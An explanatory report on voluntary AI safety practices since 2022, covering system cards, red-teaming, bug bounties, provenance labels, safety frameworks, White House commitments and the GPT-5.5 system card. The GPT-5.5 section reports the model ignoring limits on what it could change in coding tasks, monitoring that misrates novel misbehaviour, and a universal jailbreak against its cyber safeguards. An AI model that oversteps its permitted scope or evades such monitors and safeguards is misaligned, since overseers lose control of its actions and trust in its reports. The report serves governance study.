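# AI safety and transparency practices that spread among developers without a legal mandate after 2022

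## What the practices are and what came before them

Since 2022, companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, have adopted safety and transparency practices that no law at first required. They publish documents about the risks of their models, let outsiders test the models, pay people who report faults, label the media their models produce, and state in advance what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Many other businesses build products on these models without being able to inspect them.

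A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. It serves people who can use the model but cannot look inside it, such as customers, researchers and officials.

External red-teaming means that people outside the company try to make a model behave harmfully, so that the company can fix the faults they find. It is often part of pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release. Pre-deployment testing also includes tests by the company's own staff, and external red-teaming can also take place after release.

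A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a fault privately. In AI models, the fault is often a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give answers its safeguards should block. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

Provenance labels show where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. One kind, Content Credentials, is signed metadata attached to the file under a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Another kind, the watermark, is a signal in the image or sound itself that software can detect.

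A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Because these rules are conditional, much of a framework concerns models that do not exist when the company writes it.

### Voluntary practice, voluntary commitment and soft law

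A voluntary practice is something a company does regularly although no law in force requires it. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has paid outsiders for reports of critical security bugs since 2004. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow a practice, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, for instance, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would put their models through internal and external red-teaming. A company can have a practice without a commitment, or the reverse.

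Soft law is the wider category of pledges, codes and standards that cannot be directly enforced in court. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), following the legal scholars Gutierrez and Marchant, defines it as programs that set "substantive expectations" that governments cannot directly enforce. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are an example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the frontier commitments from the international AI summits, which are joint promises by companies to governments, as soft law.

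Soft law on AI was already common before 2022. Marchant counted 634 programs, about 95% of them from 2015 to 2019, and *Regulatory Markets* describes most of the frameworks and principles of that period as fairly abstract, with much agreement on words such as transparency and fairness. The later practices are more concrete. It is easier to check whether a company published a card for a given model than whether it followed a principle of fairness. Soft law can also contribute to binding law or substitute for it. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, while Canada's government relied in part on a voluntary code after a proposed AI statute stalled, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recounts.

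Whether an act counts as voluntary depends on when and where it took place. The main European dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

- 2 August 2025: the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply, at first without fines for the companies that provide them.
- 1 September 2025: China began to require labels on AI-generated content.
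- 1 January 2026: California began to require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement of the EU's model rules began, and new AI systems had to mark the media they generate. On the same day California began to require disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio from services with more than a million monthly users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out.
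- 30 September 2026: California removed the million-user threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: the EU's marking duty reached systems that were on the market before August, a short grace period that Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains.

Large American services that put machine-readable labels on images did so voluntarily in 2024, but California law required the labels by the autumn of 2026. Other practices are only partly voluntary. More than 180 organisations have signed a European code of practice on transparency, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies meet requirements that bind them whether or not they sign. Similarly, a company that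 follows a European rule for all its customers is acting voluntarily outside Europe.

### Where the practices came from

Of these practices, the system card has the clearest predecessor. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The group, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They objected that buyers had no way to learn of a model's errors before using it. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

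The model card template by Mitchell and colleagues has nine headings. The first two cover basic details of the model and its intended and unsuitable uses. The next five cover factors that might change its performance (age, skin type, camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, and results. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats. The results are the most important part. Mitchell and colleagues wanted them reported separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and sex together, because an average can hide a failure. If a group makes up 5% of the test images, a face detector can miss everyone in that group and still score 95%.

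Mitchell and colleagues filled in two model cards as examples, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each of these models does one thing. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, so the system cards of the 2020s give much of their space to how a model could be misused and to the safeguards against misuse. Like the original model cards, they leave their writers discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. They also recognised that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes.

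Bug bounties are older and come from commercial software. In October 1995 the browser company Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0. The first person to report each bug would win a prize based on the bug's importance, according to the news report *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), which survives in a mailing-list archive. Few companies followed at first. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021) says the idea took off nine years later, when Mozilla offered $500 for a critical security bug.

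Bounties developed alongside coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and the vendor gets time to repair it before the flaw becomes public. Before such arrangements, vendors and outside researchers were often adversaries. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) described how the arrangements let researchers do their work and earn money from it, while companies get the findings and time to act on them. The paper argued for similar bounties for bias and safety faults in AI, on the grounds that most knowledge of AI harms came from academics and journalists who had little access to the systems and poor relations with their makers.

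Few of software security's practices for reporting flaws had reached machine learning by 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one entry about a machine learning model appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, the public register of software flaws. It described a way to copy an email spam filter in order to get around it. The few AI bounties had mostly dealt with bias. The best known was Twitter's, which in July 2021 offered rewards to people who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm. *FLARE-AI* (2026) observes that security bounty programs frequently exclude problems of content and misuse, such as what a chatbot might say, and send those reports through other channels.

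Provenance labels began as a way to vouch for real photographs and news. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which let creators claim authorship and show a file's history. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which attached signals to news items so that audiences could check their integrity. On 22 February 2021 the two groups joined with Arm, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic to form a single standards body, C2PA. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) set out to cover the whole path from the capturing device to the viewer. It presented a technical specification in January 2022, before the boom in AI-generated images later that year. A company can publish a system card alone, but a provenance label is of little use unless editing software preserves it and the websites where people see the picture can read it.

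The other two practices have less direct precedents. Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy, and computer security firms had long sold a similar service. Safety frameworks had no direct forerunner in AI before 2023. Anthropic published the first in September of that year and modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

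### What a practice can cost

A practice is durable if companies keep it up when it delays a release, costs money or reveals something unwelcome. A company that publishes a flattering document on schedule gives little evidence of whether the practice is durable. Cases in which the practice worked against the company's interests are more informative, and this can happen in four ways.

The most common costs of these practices are money and staff time. Software companies together pay out millions in bounties each year, according to *FLARE-AI*, and their staff must also read each report, reproduce the fault and fix it. These costs are usually small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so dropping a bounty to save money suggests that a company gives it low priority.

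Delay can matter more, because developers compete to release first. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and public release. Any outside test that might change the release decision also needs an interval before release, and developers face more pressure to shorten it when a rival is about to launch.

Companies have a reason to avoid disclosing weaknesses, and they can do so without anyone noticing. Under the 2019 template, a company whose face detector worked badly for darker-skinned women would have had to publish that result for customers and journalists to read. It could have avoided this by not running the test. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warned that, without norms on disclosure, organisations "may actively prefer to avoid learning about vulnerabilities" in their AI systems.

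Finally, a practice may limit what a company can build or sell. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Such a limit is potentially the largest cost because it puts future revenue at risk, but it may cost nothing for years. Until a model reaches the threshold, nobody can observe whether the company would honour the limit, so a framework can look durable for a long time only because it has not been tested.

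### What outsiders can and cannot see

Most of the evidence about these practices comes from the companies themselves, and it can overstate or understate what they do. A company may follow a practice without documenting it publicly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only where its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%.

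Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and 11 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have poor security, or it may have good security that it does not want to describe to potential thieves. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so they have less to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Their scores are best read as a measure of what companies have disclosed, and companies have done at least that much only to the extent that the documents are truthful.

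The opposite error arises when a document exists but the developer's conduct does not match it. Wang and colleagues note that with no penalty and often no monitoring, a company can claim to take part while changing nothing, or carry out only part of a promise. A developer may accurately report ten tests in a system card and omit an eleventh that went badly, and readers would have no way to tell.

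Transparency indices measure how much developers disclose rather than how they behave, so they do not close this gap. When researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton rated ten developers on 100 indicators in 2023, they gave points for disclosure whatever its content. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company would earn the point even if it disclosed that it paid its workers less than a living wage. Meta had the highest score, 54, because it disclosed more than its competitors, which does not show whether it behaved better.

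Even good evidence that a company does what it promised does not prove that the promise caused it to do so, since it might have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report what they have done about each part of a pledge six months after making it, so that others could at least look for a change.

How much an outsider can verify also varies with the practice. Anyone can generate an image and check the file for metadata, or read the terms of a public bounty. Nobody outside a company can repeat a test that it ran on an unreleased model. The nearest substitute is a report by the external testers themselves, and its value depends on how much access they had and whether their contract allowed them to publish what they found.

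## How a practice passes from one company to others

When several companies adopt the same practice, the dates show which company was first but seldom why the others followed. A company may be copying a rival, keeping a promise to a government, answering a critic, satisfying a customer or preparing for a law, and it may have several of these reasons at once. Pledges to governments are the best documented, because companies signed a public text and researchers later compared the companies' documents with it. The evidence for most of the other reasons is circumstantial.

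### Imitation of a first mover

Safety frameworks are probably the clearest case of imitation. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three have the same basic design, which is better evidence of copying than the dates are. Anthropic also wanted other companies to follow, and describes its policy as "a model for industry-wide safety standards".

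However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have acted partly because officials expected them to. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. Imitation also cannot explain why the first company acts, since it has nobody to copy.

### The White House commitments of 2023

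On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments, an event that Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) summarises. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies made eight promises:

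1. Put models through internal and external red-teaming, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks.
2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against outside attackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop ways for users to tell that audio or images came from AI.
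6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of each significant new model.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledge covers external red-teaming, bug bounties, provenance labels and system cards, but not safety frameworks. Some signatories were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. The pledge turned these existing practices into public commitments and gave other signatories new work to do.

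Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excluded every model already on sale and any later model that only equalled them. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed without any of its models being covered.

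The Biden administration changed the wording of its voluntary commitments when it brought in a second group of companies in September 2023. Wang and colleagues note that the new version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The eight new signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

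The government could therefore recruit companies quickly, including some to which few of the commitments applied. Palantir, which sells software for using data and AI models, later pointed out that most of the commitments concerned developing foundation models, which was not its business.

The Biden administration, which had secured the companies' pledges, left office in January 2025. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the pledges. Shortly before the handover, FedScoop found that only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were still keeping them.

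The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories in December 2024 and published their replies. Schrantz (2025) wrote for Amazon on 28 January that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Google had replied on 17 January with a list of its work under each of the eight promises. Palantir said it still believed it had a role to play in responsible AI, and Inflection described its efforts promise by promise. Microsoft wrote only about a separate 2024 accord on AI and elections.

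In March 2025, after Anthropic's website stopped listing the commitments, co-founder Jack Clark said the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Amazon and Anthropic gave the plainest assurances after the change of government. These assurances were easy to give, and they do not show whether either company would have kept its promises if doing so had become difficult.

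Inflection admitted gaps in its reply. Eighteen months after promising external red-teaming, the company was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, and it had no formal watermarking system.

### What the signatories could show

Wang and colleagues' study is the most thorough check on the promises companies made to the White House. The researchers drew 30 indicators from the wording of the pledge and scored each company on what it had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement.

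| Signed | Company scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all companies is 53.3% in the published paper's results, 54% in its abstract, and 52% or 53% in other versions. The table lists Adobe at 50% rather than the 36.7% printed in the paper, because the paper's averages for the September group and for all companies can be reproduced only with a score of 50%.

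Scores varied widely between promises. Weight security scored lowest, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores support the lower figure. Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. Rewarding outside reports averaged 34%, with eight companies at zero. These low scores are surprising, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it.

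Provenance had the highest average, 92%, but that figure is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models had nothing to label and received full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Of those eight, only Apple received no points for this promise.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer could document work with less commercial value. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the pledge. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Even OpenAI missed five indicators, including those on reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses.

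Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they disclosed themselves, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue this is fair because every company could raise its score by publishing more. They also note that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure must be compatible with keeping the weights safe.

Inflection scored zero on weight security. About two weeks after the cut-off date, it told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit, and that only staff who had passed additional background checks could handle them. If these measures were already in place at the end of 2024, the rule missed them. Salesforce similarly lost a point because it cited its bug bounty as proof of compliance without saying that the bounty covered its AI systems.

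A company can also earn a point while a related problem remains. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Some practices are harder to disclose than others, so comparing two companies on the same promise is safer than concluding that companies care less about security than about labelling.

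The early signatories scored higher than the September group, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. No comparable scores exist from before July 2023, so it is unclear how much the pledge itself changed.

### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in the same month that they promised the White House they would set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on topics such as assessing dangerous capabilities and implementing a safety framework, so a company can adopt a written method instead of inventing its own. Google told the Brennan Center that the founding members and several philanthropic funders also created a fund, initially $10 million,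 for independent research on testing and red-teaming.

The forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more models to report on. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the forum, scored low, but that may also be because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

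The comparison is also slightly circular. Wang and colleagues gave seven companies a point for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, largely on the basis of membership. One point in 30 cannot explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points, but the scores are not independent evidence of what members exchange. Better evidence would be a company that joined, received a method from the forum and then changed its tests. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with some organisations outside its membership. This could make such cases easier to see.

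### Public scoring and press criticism

Outsiders can also put pressure on a company by comparing its conduct with its promises. On the first anniversary of the White House pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* drew on work by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who scored developers for the website AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded faults in its models. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically satisfied the promise but excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the pledge. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

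When criticism can be shown to have had an effect, the effect is typically an explanation like Meta's reply. The Brennan Center similarly found that several signatories of the 2024 elections accord provided evidence of progress when the accord's website, a US senator or the center itself gave them an opportunity. Some of that information might otherwise have stayed private. It is harder to establish whether the companies also changed their practices because of criticism, since their own staff may have been asking for the same changes.

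The removal of the pledge from Anthropic's website in March 2025 shows how publishing a list of commitments can expose a company to criticism it would not otherwise face. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reported that the company had earlier published a hub listing 72 promises made over 16 months. When entries disappeared, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed and complained publicly. Clark answered that the removal was unintentional, that nothing of substance had changed and that the company was working on a fix.

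Governments can make this sort of checking more regular. The White House had no procedure for monitoring its pledge, but the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI has had a public reporting framework since 2025. The framework's value depends on what companies put in their reports. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the company classifies risks, by referring readers to its existing website.

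### Business customers

A business that builds on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer tested the model. Certification is one way for a developer to answer many customers at once. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited auditors can certify that a company meets it. Schrantz wrote that Amazon's cloud business became the first major cloud provider with this certification in 2024, and mentioned it alongside the security features that Amazon offers to customers. Anthropic is also certified.

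Buyers can also write requirements into contracts. Anthropic requires suppliers that handle its data to maintain a security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. So in conventional data security, large customers do pass practices on to their suppliers.

There is little evidence that customers have spread AI safety practices in the same way. Certification covers a company's management procedures and does not show that a given model is safe. Contracts between developers and their customers are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot see how often a buyer demands a system card or an external test. The strongest evidence is indirect. Every signatory published its models' capabilities, which buyers want to know, but signatories scored much lower on promises with less obvious value to buyers.

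### Movement of staff

People can carry a practice to a new employer. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2018 model card paper, left Google in 2021 and joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts models built by others. In December 2022 Mitchell and two colleagues there released a template and a tool for writing model cards. But Hugging Face had used model cards before Mitchell arrived, so the move may explain how the practice developed there but not how it began.

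Anthropic is another plausible case of employees carrying practices to a new company, because its founders came from OpenAI. The two companies later adopted many of the same practices, but their staff also read the same research and dealt with the same officials, so ideas could have spread without anyone changing jobs. The evidence for this channel is weaker than for any other. Internal records of who proposed a practice and where that person had learned it would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

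### Preparation for expected law

Companies may adopt a practice early because they expect the law to require it later. The signatories of the White House pledge intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called the pledge a first step towards binding obligations. A company that expected such rules could spread the cost of preparing over several years. It could also hope that legislators would copy what it already did.

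In December 2025, weeks before California's requirement to publish a safety framework took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the state's law and other rules. It kept its older policy as a voluntary one, which can go beyond the law or differ from it. This late example shows that the company prepared for a law whose date it knew, but not that the prospect of a law prompted the original policy in 2023.

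That earlier influence is difficult to rule out for any practice that spread after 2022, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and companies had reason to expect European rules. Expectations in the United States were less steady. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model later led the administration to reconsider. Between those two events, a company that had adopted a practice only to prepare for federal law would have had less reason to keep it.

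### A threshold model of keeping or dropping a practice

Most of these channels work better when many companies already follow the practice. A critic can then ask why one company is the exception. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling described behaviour that depends on numbers in a similar way. He imagined residents who would accept a mixed neighbourhood but move away if too few neighbours were like them. Each move changes the surroundings of those who remain, which can produce a sharply divided town that hardly anyone wanted.

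The sociologist Mark Granovetter generalised the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his best-known example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person starts, a second follows, and eventually everyone takes part. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, so two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently.

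The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to keep a voluntary practice. It keeps the practice if

c < b + q·s·L

Here c is the cost of the practice, and b is the benefit, such as finding faults early, that the company gets from it whatever its rivals do. If the company drops the practice, q is the chance that outsiders notice. The share of rivals that keep the practice is s, and L is the loss of reputation that the company would suffer if all its rivals kept the practice and outsiders noticed that the company had dropped it.

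Suppose, for illustration, that c = 2, b = 1, q = 0.5 and L = 4. If 60% of rivals keep the practice, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.2, which is more than c, so the company keeps the practice too. If the share falls to 40%, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the company drops the practice. The tipping point is a share of (c − b)/(q·L), which is 50% here.

Visibility matters a great deal in this model. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the tipping point falls to about 0.31, so the practice can survive with far fewer followers. If q is only 0.25, the right-hand side never exceeds 2, so the company drops the practice even when every rival keeps it. Practices that outsiders can check, such as a published system card, should therefore last longer than equally expensive ones that outsiders cannot see. A company keeps a practice whose private benefit exceeds its cost, whatever its rivals do.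 The first company to adopt a practice must have a private benefit that exceeds the cost, or a motive outside the model, because s is zero when it adopts.

When companies differ in their willingness to keep a practice, the effect of one dropping it depends on which one it is. In a group of five, for example, the first might keep the practice regardless of the others, while the remaining four need at least one, two, three and four rivals respectively to keep it. If the most reluctant company drops the practice, the other four keep it. If the first company drops it instead, the most reluctant one has only three rivals left with the practice and drops it too. The next most reluctant then has only two and does the same, and so on until none of them follows the practice.

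Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause may be an example of pressure from rivals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. This fits a low value of s, but it fits a rise in c at least as well, because a pause sets a company back further when rivals are moving faster. The model treats c and s as separate, although in a race one affects the other. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the resulting cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and so give every company a further reason to loosen its own.

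The model also counts all rivals equally, although a market leader's conduct probably matters more than a small firm's. It has no term for legal penalties, and it treats L as fixed even though public and political interest in safety can change within months. It assumes that a company either keeps a practice or drops it, but a company can also keep the name and do less under it, for example by excluding jailbreaks from a bug bounty. That lowers the cost, and outsiders are less likely to notice than if the company had ended the practice.

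## System cards

Outsiders can easily see whether a new model came with a system card, but not what the card leaves out. How much a card reveals depends on how the company tests the model and what it decides to publish.

### How a company makes a card

The company that sells the model also writes its card, and much of the content comes from reports that staff have already prepared for the company's own leaders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, sets out the steps:

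1. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that would suggest a dangerous capability.
2. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper study, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory trials.
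4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could come about, which protections would prevent it and how well they work.
5. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
6. OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasons for the release. It may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

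The framework's section on disclosure lists what OpenAI will publish but does not name anyone who must approve the wording.

The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI has promised to halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

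Companies often test a slightly different version of a model from the one they sell. Outside testers usually receive a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. For the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's framework also calls for testing a variant that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools and settings. With the ordinary product, testers could mistake a refusal for inability, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

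SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release. The checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology and grades AI companies, reported that Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests but described the changes in its documentation.

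An updated model does not always get a full set of new tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic said its policy required full testing only if a model was notably more capable in risky areas or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and reported them.

Most cards now appear on the day of release, and companies continue to edit them afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction about training data. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on a reasoning benchmark's public training questions, but it had also used the public test questions. The reported score came from separate questions that the model had not seen in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also lists its changes. One narrowed a promise about "all future models"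 above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said was the wording of its original commitment. Public lists of changes let readers find edits that would be easy to miss in such long documents.

### From test result to release in the GPT-5.5 card

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card first briefly describes the training data, listing broad sources such as the public internet, business partners and users, but no particular dataset.

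In the next sections, on everyday safety, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 92.5% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult prompts about extremism, while three earlier models had scored 100%. OpenAI states that the declines in most categories are not statistically significant but does not identify which ones are. The score on hate speech also fell, from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI investigated and found that the supposed failures were requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

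OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of these attacks, down from 99.8% for its predecessor. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI did not say exactly what it was measuring. He also thought the earlier score was too high for a realistic test.

Further sections cover health advice, factual errors and bias. OpenAI tested for errors using conversations in which users had complained about an earlier model's mistakes. Each claim by GPT-5.5 was 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because the new model made more claims per answer. OpenAI published both figures, although the 23% alone would have made the model look better.

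The alignment section covers whether the model does what its developers and users intend. In one test, OpenAI replayed recent coding work by its own staff, with GPT-5.5 taking over partway through each task. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, for example by ignoring limits on what it could change. Almost all of the misbehaviour was minor. Serious misbehaviour, at level 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and OpenAI found none at level 4.

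OpenAI also tested how well its monitoring software detected kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had described to it. The software still flagged 95% of serious cases at level 2 or above, but rated fewer than half at level 3. This matters because OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4.

The card then covers the three dangers in the Preparedness Framework, and its pages on cyberattacks show most clearly how OpenAI turns a test result into a decision. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI then had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, over several days. It found credible flaws and partly exploited some of them, but it never produced a complete working attack.

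OpenAI compared these results with its definition of Critical, which requires a model to build working attacks of every severity on many well-defended systems without human help, or to devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 could do neither and rated it High. This conclusion depends on what the model failed to do, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Better tools, longer runs or further training could reveal more.

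The High rating meant that OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before releasing the model. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one examines them and blocks dangerous answers. The company also investigates suspicious accounts and reserves some of the model's abilities for security professionals whose identity it has verified.

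The UK government's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that outside experts had found in separate tests. The Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal version of the same account, and the release went ahead. Readers of the card can follow this reasoning and see that one important check was incomplete.

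OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the same High rating in biology and chemistry as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 beat the typical expert's score of 22.1% on questions about failed virology experiments, but fell short of the experts' 54% on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. It also performed poorly on two harder tasks, recognising which proteins bind to a target and designing DNA sequences.

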